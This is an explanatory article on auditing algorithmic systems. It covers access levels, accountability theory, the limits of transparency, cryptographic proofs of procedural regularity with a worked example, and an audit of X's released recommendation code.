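# Transparency and accountability in auditing algorithmic systems where they are used

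## What algorithm audits, transparency and accountability are

An algorithm audit is a systematic check of whether software that scores, ranks, selects or generates content does what someone has claimed, expected or required of it. Welfare offices use such software to choose claims for investigation, employers to sort applicants, hospitals to spot patients whose condition may worsen, and social media companies to decide which post a user sees first. Lawmakers increasingly rely on audits to regulate such software. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools, and the European Union's AI Act provides for assessments of systems it classes as high-risk (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026, *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*). In *Auditer l'IA*, Guillaud (2026) calls auditing the main tool of AI regulation everywhere, and warns that it may become the only one and become less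 effective with use.

Transparency means making information about a system available, such as its code, data, documents or test results. Accountability is a relation in which a person or organisation must explain and justify their conduct to a body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Scholars call that body a forum, and it may be a court, a regulator, a council or the public. Political talk often conflates transparency with accountability.

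### A rent-subsidy tool and its parts

Imagine a city office that pays a subsidy to tenants on low incomes. Some applications overstate the rent or leave out income, and the office has too few staff to check every one, so it buys a screening tool. The tool is fictional, but its design is ordinary. It has six parts:

- the code, which reads an application, computes a risk score from 0 to 100 and places the file in a queue;
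- the parameters, numbers that a training program derived from ten years of old files, and that fix how much each fact about the applicant (a recent move, say, or an irregular income) adds to the score;
- the threshold, which is 70, because a manager worked out that the team could investigate the files that score 70 or more and no others;
- the input data, which come from the application form and from a city income register that runs three months behind;
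- the caseworker who reads the score, and who can ask for bank statements, hold back the payment or approve the file;
- the appeal route, which consists of a form, a six-week deadline and an official with the power to reverse the decision.

Most people use "the algorithm" to mean the code and parameters, but a fault in other parts of the system could also cost a tenant a month's rent money. For example, the register may still list a job that the tenant lost in January. Identical software can also lead to different outcomes if one caseworker takes a score of 71 as proof of fraud and another takes it as a reason to phone the applicant. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) distinguishes an AI model, which is one component, from the AI system that contains it. Researchers who describe such systems as sociotechnical also count the people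 and institutions as part of the system. In this wide sense, an algorithmic system is the software together with the data, settings, staff and rules through which it takes effect. Its deployment context is the place, users, procedures, incentives and other software among which it operates.

### Flagging the wrong people

Suppose that 1,000 applications arrive in a month and that 50 of them contain a real overstatement. The tool flags 135 files: 40 of the 50 faulty ones and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Each of those 95 is a false positive, a person or case that the system flags wrongly. The false positive rate is the share of correct applications that the tool flags:

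95 / (95 + 855) = 95 / 950 = 10%

This is easily confused with the share of flagged people who did nothing wrong, which is much larger. Of the 135 tenants under investigation, 95 filled in the form correctly, or about 70%. Overall accuracy is even less informative. The tool sorts 89.5% of applications correctly, but a tool that never flagged anybody would be right about 95% of them.

The share of flagged people who are innocent also depends on prevalence, meaning how common overstatement is. If only 10 applications in 1,000 were faulty, the same tool with the same rates would flag 8 of those and 99 correct ones, so more than nine in ten investigations would be of tenants who had done nothing wrong. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (Magaard, 2026) draws on a decade of audit work in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and Asia Pacific, and lists performance claims that fail once prevalence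 is taken into account among four recurring patterns.

An average can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose 250 of the 950 correct applications come from tenants who moved within the past year. The tool flags 60 of them, and 35 of the other 700. The false positive rate is then 24% for recent movers and 5% for everyone else, although the overall rate is still 10%. Someone has to set a standard before auditors can judge whether that gap is acceptable.

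### What counts as an audit

An audit starts with a standard. *Auditing AI* (2026), an MIT Press book by eleven scholars, lawyers and journalists who write as the Marquand House Collective, defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the core claims made for an AI system, or of the expectations or standards that apply to it. Diakopoulos (2026) adopts this definition in *Auditing AI Behavior*. For example, an audit could test the claim that the subsidy tool flags at most one correct application in ten, which the tool meets. It could also test whether the tool treats recent movers with correct applications like anyone else, which it does not.

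Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit more strictly. The assessment must be independent of the team that built the system, measure a specific, named target against stated expectations, and aim for accountability. A paper that trains a hypothetical fraud model and measures its bias would not qualify, because the model is not part of a real system.

In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, one of the book's authors, connects algorithm audits to studies that social scientists began in the 1960s to find out whether American employers and lenders were obeying new civil rights laws. Metaxa also contrasts algorithm audits with financial audits, in which a company has to hand over its data. AI auditors typically work from the outside, without the company's consent or cooperation.

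That is not true of every auditor, though. An internal auditor of the subsidy tool would work for the city or the vendor but would not have helped build the tool. If the product team checks its own work, Diakopoulos prefers to call it "evaluation" or "assurance". A commissioned auditor is an outside firm that the city or the vendor hires. An independent auditor has no contract with either, and might be a newspaper, a university group or a tenants' association.

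Auditors with a contract usually get better access. According to Birhane and colleagues, however, they typically seek to minimise the liability of the organisation they examine, which often selects and pays them. Auditors without a contract can choose their own questions, but they struggle to get the information they need, and the company may retaliate when they publish. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* concludes that self-assessment is unlikely to suffice, partly because organisations may go easier on themselves than an outsider would.

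Authors label auditors differently, which causes confusion. Birhane and colleagues class a hired outside firm as internal because it is under contract, and they apply the same label even to the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires. In its glossary, NTIA calls the same firm a second party and reserves "third party" for an auditor with no such contract. Published audits by outside auditors are scarce in much of the world. Magaard counts fewer than twenty audits of systems in use across the Global South in the past decade, compared with hundreds of documented public-sector algorithms, and attributes the gap more to a lack of funding than to a lack of skill.

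Timing changes what an audit can find. Before launch, the city could run the tool on last year's applications and compute all the rates above, but it could not learn what caseworkers do with a score of 71, since none of them has seen one yet. Diakopoulos considers such early checks particularly necessary for certain high-risk or rare scenarios, where waiting for the event would be a poor way to learn. After launch, an auditor can examine what happened to actual applicants, once a year or whenever a complaint arrives, but by then some tenants have gone without their money. The records may also be incomplete. If caseworkers investigate only flagged files, the records will not show how many applications that scored 69 were faulty.

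### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

An auditor's findings depend heavily on what the auditor can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access, three of which matter most for the subsidy tool.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
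| Black-box | The ability to submit applications and read the scores | Does the score rise if only the date of the last move changes? | Does some rare combination of answers, which no one has tried, send the score to 100? |
| White-box | The code and the parameters | Which facts about an applicant raise the score, and by how much? | Were the old files behind the parameters a fair sample of all applications? |
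| Outside-the-box | Training data, documents, deployment settings, interviews with staff | Who chose the threshold of 70, and why? | What score will the running tool give to a particular application? |

Black-box testing can prove that a system has a fault by triggering it. But as Casper and colleagues point out, no finite number of queries can prove that a system has no faults unless the auditor makes further assumptions about it. A developer who knows the test cases in advance can also adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying problem. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, nevertheless treat black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. The two papers are compatible, since the minimum may not be enough. Companies have an interest in how much access auditors get. While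 lobbying over a draft of the AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input-output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

Researchers don't agree on how to classify access to source code. Casper and colleagues treat it as outside-the-box access, along with the documents, while Cen and Alur treat it as white-box access, along with the model's parameters. The second usage is more natural for a small system like the subsidy tool, because the code and parameters together determine the score.

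An auditor who checks only how accurate an algorithm's predictions are can miss faults in the choice of what to predict. Ragnedda and Ruiu recall a 2019 study of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for additional care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future costs competently. But the health system had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Using a measure closer to medical need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who compared the scores with later spending would have found little to object to, but with the design documents could have asked why the algorithm used spending as a proxy for illness.

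### What makes someone accountable

An auditor can find such a fault without anyone being obliged to respond. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, wanted a test for whether European officials and agencies are accountable to anyone at all, but found the ordinary use of "accountability" too loose to provide one. He defined it more narrowly as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

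Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since one could argue that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them because he thinks the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, separates an account from a report that the actor volunteers. He counts fines, forced resignations and damaging publicity as sanctions, and he does not require the forum to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman may expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

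If the city published everything it has on the subsidy tool, including the 24% and the 5%, an identifiable actor, the office, would have supplied information about its conduct. Publication would achieve no other step towards accountability. The office would have addressed the figures to no one in particular and been free to withhold them. No reader could compel it to explain why recent movers fare worse, or penalise it if they found the gap intolerable. Bovens regards open information as a prerequisite of accountability but not a form of it, because publication does not necessarily lead to scrutiny by a specific forum.

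Suppose instead that a city council committee can summon the head of the office, ask about the 24%, reject the answer and cut off the tool's budget. The head of the office is now accountable for the figures, even though the figures themselves haven't changed.

American Airlines developed the booking software SABRE for travel agents in 1960. Rival airlines noticed that their flights kept disappearing from the search results and compiled evidence from outside, which Penn Engineering presents as one of the earliest known AI audits. In 1983 the US Civil Aeronautics Board, then the industry's regulator, opened an investigation. The airline's president replied, in essence, that American had built the system to favour its own flights. The Board eventually banned what it termed "display bias". The rivals had the data, but they needed a regulator to demand an explanation and change the rules.

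Many audits never reach such a forum. NTIA's glossary describes information and evaluations as accountability inputs, and the consequences that regulators, courts and markets impose as outputs. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, law firms, government bodies and others, and found that only a subset led to the accountability their authors wanted. The effects of academic audits were often unclear, at least at the time of publication. Foxglove, a British non-profit that pursues legal challenges on behalf of people harmed by algorithmic systems, achieved more, including an end to the Home Office's use of an algorithm for sorting visa applications.

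Bovens's classification gives the subsidy tool at least five kinds of forum: the council (political), a court (legal), an ombudsman or audit office (administrative), the caseworkers' professional body (professional) and a tenants' association (social). They would judge by different criteria, and social forums often lack the power to impose anything. Any forum that takes up the case faces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The vendor trained the model, another department let the income register fall behind, a manager picked 70, and a caseworker stopped the payment. A forum can hold the office liable as a body, make its director answer for everyone below, or try to establish what each person contributed. The last option is the fairest to the individuals, but it requires knowing who did what.

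## Why being able to see a system may not make anyone answerable for it

A forum that wants to know who did what in the rent-subsidy office will probably start by asking for documents. Reformers often propose that such an office publish everything in advance so that nobody has to ask. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford dispute the reasoning behind that proposal in *Seeing without knowing* (online 2016, print 2018). They describe a chain of inference, common in writing about algorithms, in which observing a system yields facts, enough facts yield knowledge, and knowledge lets people govern the system and hold it accountable.

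The idea is much older than software. Sweden gave publishers a right to see government records in 1766, and Jeremy Bentham argued in the 1790s that people behave better the more strictly others watch them. Ananny and Crawford add the example of New York's eighteenth-century "lantern laws", which served the people watching by requiring Black, mixed-race and Indigenous slaves to carry a lamp if they went out after dark without a white companion.

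### Ten limits of disclosure

Ananny and Crawford list ten ways in which transparency can fail to produce accountability. Several concern the people who are supposed to act on what they see. Disclosure can lack the power to change anything, because exposure only works on those who are vulnerable to shame. Data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information, have so far withstood calls for openness, and if a corrupt practice continues after its exposure, the public may become more cynical. Disclosure also puts a burden on individuals, who must find the information, interpret it and have somewhere to discuss it. This approach assumes a market in which informed customers choose well, but a tenant who dislikes the subsidy tool cannot apply to another city's office.

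Openness also does not reliably build trust. Ananny and Crawford found little empirical work confirming that it does, and distrust can lead people to withhold information. Leonardo da Vinci withheld the details of his submarine designs because he expected people to use them for murder. Experts may also use disclosure to serve their own professional interests, making a show of openness to establish their authority while keeping control over who counts as qualified. Drug and tobacco companies have exploited public scientific data to manufacture doubt about the effects of their products.

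Publication can also do harm. It can expose vulnerable people to hostile authorities. The organisers of the Underground Railroad, for example, depended on secrecy to help people escape from slavery. Organisations can hide information by releasing too much of it, as when one answers a request for records with hundreds of reams of printouts. And a demand for transparency can wrongly imply that the only options are secrecy and total openness. Edward Snowden took a middle course by giving the surveillance files he took from the US National Security Agency to journalists he trusted, who decided what the public needed to see.

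The remaining limits are about knowledge. People learn how a complex system works by changing it and watching what happens, so someone who only sees the parts may not understand them. Even engineers with complete access to the design could not say precisely where the fault lay when Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas. A system that learns from new data, or that its owner keeps adjusting, will also soon differ from the disclosed version.

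Ananny and Crawford's argument is conceptual and illustrated with cases, and it doesn't estimate how often disclosure fails. The ten limits also need different remedies. A council committee with the power to cut the office's budget would largely fix the disconnection from power, regardless of how much the office publishes. Reams of printouts need to be replaced with better disclosure, while information that could cause harm needs a narrower audience. Ananny and Crawford accept that holding a system accountable may require access to its code, but they argue that access will not be enough.

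### Looking across a system

They propose looking across a system instead of inside it. They take the wide, sociotechnical view of what a system includes, and see its power in the connections among its parts. For the subsidy tool, this means following one application from the form to the income register, the score, the caseworker and the appeal, and asking at each step who could have changed the result, rather than reading the tool's parameters.

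This gives an auditor a wider scope but little method. Ananny and Crawford turn each limit of transparency into a question. If transparency relies on active individuals, do those individuals have the skills and associations that oversight requires? If people who can see a whole system cannot explain its failures, should anyone have built it? These are good questions for a council to ask before it buys a tool, but they do not tell an auditor which files to sample, what standard to apply or where to stop. Deciding where to stop is difficult because the connections of a rent-subsidy tool eventually lead to the whole housing market.

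Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, offer something closer to a checklist. Computer scientists routinely simplify a problem by treating a program as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. The paper names five "traps" that this habit sets for people who try to build fair software. The subsidy tool could fall into all of them:

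- **Framing:** leaving out part of the system on which fairness depends. The vendor equalises the scores of two groups, but caseworkers phone tenants from one group and suspend payments to tenants from the other.
- **Portability:** moving a tool to a setting where its assumptions fail. A university town buys the tool, and it flags students because they move every year.
- **Formalism:** taking a formula for the whole meaning of a contested idea such as fairness. The false positive rates are now equal, and tenants still object that nobody gave them reasons or a hearing.
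- **Ripple effects:** overlooking how a tool changes the practice it enters. Caseworkers who used to read every file stop reading those that score below 70.
- **Solutionism:** assuming that the best answer involves technology. Most overstatements come from a badly worded question about rent, and a new form would prevent them.

An auditor can check for most of these by comparing what happens to tenants with equal scores, recomputing the error rates on the university town's files, and observing caseworkers before and after the launch.

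### An audience that can object

Someone also has to read what the auditor publishes. In *Transparent to whom?*, Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue that transparency leads to accountability only where there is a critical audience, meaning people informed enough to assess a model and willing to challenge it. They studied eight cases of models in use in government and industry over two and a half years, drawing on interviews, observation and documents.

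One example is the 2050 Calculator, an energy and emissions model that the UK government released as open source so that anyone could explore its workings. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people had become less inclined to contest the results, apparently because the label "open source" alone reassured them. This is the developers' impression, with no closed model for comparison, but it is plausible that openness can reduce scrutiny if everyone assumes someone else has checked.

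Expert audiences may also fail to question a system. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British pensions model, and was well placed to do so because it used a model of the same type. Kemper and Kolkman think this also made it unlikely to question whether that type of model was suitable. Even insiders may understand only part of a system. A Pensim2 developer told the researchers how the spreadsheets applied certain parameters but did not know how those parameters had been derived.

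The rival airlines that exposed the bias in SABRE's search results had expertise, money and a commercial motive. Tenants wrongly under investigation have a motive but lack the expertise and money, so publication helps them mainly if a newspaper, legal charity or ombudsman takes an interest.

A capable audience also needs to agree on what it is looking for. The technology scholar danah boyd made this point to a European Parliament round table in November 2016, in remarks that Data & Society published as *Transparency ≠ Accountability*. People disagree about whether fairness means giving everyone the same opportunity or reducing inequality, and inspecting code will not settle that. In boyd's view, accountability depends on defining such terms, a task largely separate from understanding the software.

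### Why source code is neither sufficient nor necessary

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) draws on computer science and law to argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

Reading code is an unreliable way to predict what a program will do. OpenSSL, which hundreds of thousands of web servers used for security, contained a serious flaw known as Heartbleed for more than two years. Its code was public throughout, experts worked with it regularly, and the best commercial tools for finding that class of error missed it. As boyd notes, everyone even agreed on what the code was supposed to do. Rice's theorem, from 1953, also implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Proofs about particular programs are still possible, and are much easier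 if programmers design the software with proof in mind.

Even a skilled reader may be unable to tell from a system's code or published rules how it decided a case. The same code can behave differently depending on the time of day or the version of another program on the machine. In a machine-learning system, the rule that decides cases comes from the data, and the source code shows only how the system learns. A tenant who understands the published rule still cannot tell whether the office used it in her case or an official singled her out.

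Kroll and colleagues therefore aim for procedural regularity, which means that the decision-maker fixed one rule before knowing whom it would affect and applied it to everyone. Each decision must be reproducible from the rule and the inputs, and if the process uses random numbers, no interested party may control them. An office can prove all this with two cryptographic tools while keeping both the rule and the applicants' data secret.

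A *commitment* lets an office fix a digital object, such as its scoring program, without revealing it. The office computes a short string from the object and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the object from the string, so the commitment is "hiding". The office keeps an opening key, which it can later use to show which object it committed to. It cannot feasibly find a different object and key that fit the same string, so the commitment is also "binding".

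A *zero-knowledge proof* shows others that a statement is true without revealing why. Kroll and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want the richer one to pay for lunch. Such a proof lets them establish who is richer without either learning what the other is worth.

#### A worked example

Suppose the office replaces its tool with a simple public rule. A tenant gets 2 points for each move in the past year and 1 point for each month of income missing from the register, and the office investigates anyone with 5 points or more. One tenant has moved once and has three missing months, so her score is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The office wants to prove, without publishing her details, that it applied the rule.

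It can use a standard scheme called a Pedersen commitment. To hide a number *m*, the office picks a random key *r* and computes

C = 2^*m* × 3^*r* (mod 23)

where "mod 23" means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. With the keys 5 and 7, the office publishes two numbers:

- for the one move: 2^1 × 3^5 = 486, which leaves 3;
- for the three months: 2^3 × 3^7 = 17,496, which leaves 16.

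Multiplying powers adds their exponents. Anyone can therefore apply the rule to the published numbers without knowing what they hide, by squaring the first (which doubles the hidden number) and multiplying by the second (which adds to it):

3² × 16 = 144, which leaves 6.

So 6 must be a commitment to the tenant's score, and its key is 2 × 5 + 7 = 17. The office announces the score, 5, and the key. Anyone can confirm that 2^5 × 3^17 also leaves a remainder of 6. The score therefore follows from the hidden answers by the announced rule, and the answers stay hidden except for what can be inferred from the score.

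The office could cheat with numbers this small, because a score of 4 with the key 2 also leaves 6. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second key with numbers that size.

General zero-knowledge proofs extend the idea to complicated rules and to secret ones. In the scheme of Kroll and colleagues, the office publishes commitments to the rule (A), the tenant's data (B) and the decision (C) for each case. It adds a proof that applying the rule in A to the data in B gives the decision in C. If every tenant's proof refers to the same A, everyone can see that the office used one rule throughout. If a tenant sues, the court can order the office to reveal what it committed to, and can assume that the contents would hurt the office's case if it refuses.

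#### What the proof leaves open

"Accountable Algorithms" applies its scheme to the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which awards 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. The lottery software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun a draw and get the same result. Publishing the list of applicants would have invaded their privacy. If people suspect that officials pick the winners, the winners may face reprisals at home as supposed American collaborators. Officials first announced incorrect results for the 2012 lottery, after programming errors and lax management.

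In the redesign, the State Department would commit to its code well before the draw, and to the applications it received. It would create a random seed jointly with outside organisations or at a public ceremony, record it, and derive every random choice from it. An overseer could then replay the draw exactly. But the department could still enter invented applicants and give their places to people it favours. Kroll and colleagues concede that preventing this is technically difficult, and point to research on secure voting for methods.

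The same proof would leave more questions unanswered for the subsidy tool. It would show that the office used the data in B, but not whether the income register was up to date or what the caseworker did with the score. Most importantly, it would not show that the rule is a good one. If the original tool came with proofs, each of the 60 recent movers it wrongly flagged would receive a valid certificate that the office had treated them like everyone else.

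Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy. They also discuss techniques for building fairer rules, but someone must first define the kind of fairness to enforce. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that technical tools alone will not prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes. Her objection is decisive against anyone who treats proof of procedural regularity as proof of fairness, but such proof can still stop an office from announcing one rule and applying another.

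### What an auditor still needs to see

An evasive organisation could use these criticisms as an excuse to disclose nothing. But a council committee can question the head of the subsidy office about the 24% false positive rate only if somebody has been able to calculate it. In 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave emoji "reactions" five times the weight of "likes". The company's data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur recount the case in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* and suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have pushed the company to justify those weights or drop them.

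They rank kinds of access by the conclusions each can support. The same training data or training procedure can produce many different models, so neither can establish how a particular model behaves. That requires access to the trained model, so they make black-box access the minimum. How much more access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor has to prove and to whom.

Cen and Alur express this as a hypothesis test. Suppose the council requires that the subsidy tool's false positive rates for recent movers and for everyone else differ by no more than 5 percentage points. Let *g* be the gap minus 0.05, so that the tool complies if *g* is zero or less. The full records show 60 wrongly flagged out of 250 recent movers and 35 out of 700 others:

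*g* = 0.24 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.14

Any set of files could show some gap by chance, and the standard error measures the typical size of such a gap. Here the standard error is about 0.028, so *g* is five standard errors above zero and the breach is clear.

Suppose the office hands over only 45 files. The tool flagged 6 of 25 correct applications from recent movers and 1 of 20 from other tenants. These rates are the same as before, but the standard error has grown to about 0.098, so *g* is only 1.4 standard errors above zero. By a common convention, an auditor needs at least 1.64 to reject the starting assumption. The tool therefore passes if the law presumes that it complies. If the law presumes that it does not, the office has to prove that the gap is small, which it cannot do with 45 files, so the tool fails.

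An office that is presumed compliant benefits from releasing as little as possible, but if it is presumed non-compliant, it has a reason to open its records. This partly answers the complaint that disclosure has no connection to power, because a rule about the burden of proof is a form of power over the office.

Casper and colleagues give further reasons why black-box access is not enough for an audit. The auditor's choice of queries shapes the result, and a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased. The auditor also cannot study the system's parts separately, so if a filter blocks a model's worst outputs, the auditor cannot tell whether the model itself is safe. Explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable, which matters where people have a legal right to know why a system decided against them. Casper and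 colleagues want auditors to have white-box and outside-the-box access as well, and to state what access they had so that readers can judge the findings.

Companies object that such access would leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run their analyses through an interface that prevents them from copying the model, or work in secure rooms under legal duties of confidentiality. These arrangements avoid the false choice between secrecy and openness that Ananny and Crawford warn about, since they let qualified examiners inspect a system without making it public.

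The defenders of access and its critics are mostly answering different questions. The defenders ask what an auditor must see to justify a finding, while Ananny and Crawford ask whether seeing a system leads to control over it. The subsidy office could ignore even a well-founded finding. Cen and Alur accept part of this criticism. They note that a black-box audit does not reveal what the developers intended, does not necessarily tell the developers what to fix, and may not help someone the system has harmed get redress.

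The critics are right on the one point where they really conflict with Cen and Alur, who write that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. That is true at most of the same model with the same settings and inputs. It does not extend to the late register or the caseworker, and even the software may behave differently under test. Kroll and colleagues recall that Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests. Cen and Alur themselves list ensuring that audit evidence reflects a system's behaviour in deployment as a problem for future work.

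The critics, however, exaggerate how much it matters that engineers cannot always explain their own systems. An auditor can establish that the tool wrongly flags 24% of recent movers even if the auditor doesn't know why, and a council can demand a remedy on that basis alone.

### Records that change the work they describe

Auditors who look beyond the model depend on logs, documents and other records that the organisation's own staff produce. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) study how having to keep such records changes an organisation. They build on Philip Agre, who in 1993 used the word "capture" for the way organisations rearrange human activity so that computers can track it. In accountability capture, people reorganise their work to produce the records needed for accountability, and some start to do work for the sake of the record.

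For example, some companies that require staff to come into the office count how often they tap their badges at the door. Employees who learned of this began "coffee badging", which means tapping in, staying briefly and going home. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours, which meant recording departures as well.

To look for such effects around algorithmic systems, Chappidi and colleagues recruited 400 working professionals with software experience through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. A screening survey identified those who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems, and 100 of them completed the full questionnaire, which combined multiple-choice questions with optional free text. They came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience.

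| Response | Share of the 100 respondents |
|---|---|
| The organisation automatically records information about its system | 87% |
| It keeps records to monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| It keeps records to comply with laws and regulations | 31% |
| Employees tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23% |
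| Employees changed their behaviour after record-keeping began | 22% |

Of the 58 respondents who saw a change in their organisation, 50 considered it positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful and thorough. Others said staff had grown depressed, or described an "Orwellian feeling". The most troubling answer for an auditor came from a respondent who had seen people change information en masse to meet their performance targets, then change it back after the audit.

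The survey is better evidence that these things happen than of how often they happen. The respondents came from an online panel and reported on their own workplaces, and nobody inspected the records or compared organisations before and after they introduced record-keeping. Respondents may not have known about evasion by their colleagues or may have preferred not to mention it. However, the high figure for staff monitoring suggests a motive. A caseworker who expects her manager to judge her by the log has a reason to write down whatever looks best, including that she read a file she only opened.

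If the subsidy office published a dated cryptographic commitment to its case log every evening, an auditor could detect whether anyone had rewritten old entries before the audit. But this check would not catch the caseworker's false note about the file she never read, because the note was already false when she wrote it.

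## X's feed: published code, a commissioned audit and a field experiment

The social media platform X, formerly Twitter, has two feeds. "Following" lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. "For you", the default, shows posts that an algorithm selects and orders, many of them from accounts the user does not follow. X has published much of the code behind "For you". Economists have run a randomised experiment on X's users, an accounting firm has audited the company under European law, and the European Commission has investigated and fined it.

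### Reading the released code

Twitter first published a large part of its recommendation code in March 2023, months after Elon Musk bought the company. Musk promised that anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The company updated the release in July 2023 and September 2025, though no law required it to publish any of the code.

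Bekavac and Mayer (2026), two researchers at the University of St. Gallen, audited the 2025 version. Audits of this kind are rare. They cite a review of 176 algorithm audits that found only one based on source code, and that one examined news apps. X's release has about 615,000 lines spread over dozens of services. Reading it from beginning to end is impractical, and even a complete reading would miss the settings that X keeps elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer therefore started from what users see and traced it back to its sources, a procedure they call a backwards walk:

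1. List the parts to inspect. They collected the features that X's help pages and staff describe as live or new, such as the use of Grok, X's large language model. They used these statements only to decide where to look.
2. Enter the code where it assembles the timeline, and follow its connections to each part on the list.
3. Check that each part is reachable, meaning that the pipeline behind the current feed really calls it. Set everything else aside.
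4. Trace every piece of information that a part uses back to its origin, until the origin turns up in the release or the trail leaves it.
5. Classify each part by how much of it an outsider can inspect, and record every missing origin as a "dead-end".

The last step uses four classes:

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its numbers | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
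| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the numbers X uses in production | A factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow (0.75 in the code, but X can override it) |
| Interface only | A call to an outside service, and the kind of answer that comes back | The labels that Grok attaches to posts |
| Opaque | A name | An internal table of "evergreen" posts |

#### One reply on its way to a stranger's feed

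Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the classes with a reply that X's software could show to a viewer who does not follow the reply's author. The author pays for X's blue checkmark.

When the viewer opens "For you", the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. About 35 sources supply posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, and the reply comes from one of these sources. Settings not included in the published code determine which sources run and how much each contributes. Simple filters, which an outsider can inspect fully, then drop duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen and anything older than 48 hours.

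Next, the software looks up whether the reply's author has a paid checkmark and how well the reply matches the viewer's interests. If X has turned on the Grok layer, the software also fetches Grok's labels. It then attaches this information to the reply. All of the information comes from services that X has not released.

A machine-learning model called Navi then estimates 15 probabilities, such as the chance that the viewer will like the reply or answer it. The checkmark is among Navi's inputs, but the release does not include Navi, so outsiders cannot tell whether paying for a checkmark raises or lowers these estimates. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. It then reduces the total twice, once because the viewer does not follow the author and once because the post is a reply. In the code, each reduction multiplies the score by 0.75, so the reply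 keeps about 56% of it.

If X has turned them on, four more filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. An auditor can read the filters but cannot find out what makes Grok label a post as spam. The remaining posts appear in the finished feed alongside advertisements, account suggestions and other modules.

#### Thirty weights set to zero

The weights reflect what X wants from its users. The release defines 30 of them, each with a default value of 0.0. If X used those values, every post would score zero, so the company must set the working values somewhere else.

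A small invented example shows how much depends on them. Suppose the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and gives post B a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, A wins by 0.11 to 0.07. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, the scores become

A: 0.10 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.37

B: 0.04 + 27 × 0.03 = 0.85

and B wins easily. The ratio of 27 is a real one. Messing, who analysed the first release in April 2023, found it in a file that accompanied some related code. The 2025 release contains no working values from which anyone could update it.

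The code does restrict the weights a little. The weight for the chance that a viewer will report a post can only be zero or negative, so expected reports can never help a post. But 22 of the 30 weights can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so for most kinds of engagement, a reader of the code cannot tell whether X rewards or penalises them. This strongly supports the argument that source code alone does not explain a system's decisions.

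#### Thirteen dead-ends

The missing weights are one of 13 dead-ends that Bekavac and Mayer found in code that the current feed depends on.

| Part of the system | What the release lacks | What an auditor cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The Navi model; Phoenix, an alternative model that is off by default; the working values of the weights | Which behaviour X rewards, and how much a checkmark counts |
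| Profiles of users | The service that scores how well a post matches a viewer's interests; the data and settings for the reputation score | How interests and reputation affect ranking |
| Grok | The model and its prompts; the definitions of its labels; the identifiers of its topics | How Grok judges a post |
| Lists | The origin of the evergreen table; the contents of an evergreen video index; the origin of the gold, grey and legacy checkmarks | Who gets special treatment, and by what criteria |
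| Videos | The whole product behind a row of videos in the feed | How X selects those videos |
| Switches | The on/off settings for Grok, Phoenix, evergreen posts and some logging | Which of these parts run at all |

X may have good reasons for some of these gaps. An exact description of the spam filter would help spammers evade it, and the ranking model would help competitors. But outsiders cannot check whether secrecy is justified in a particular case.

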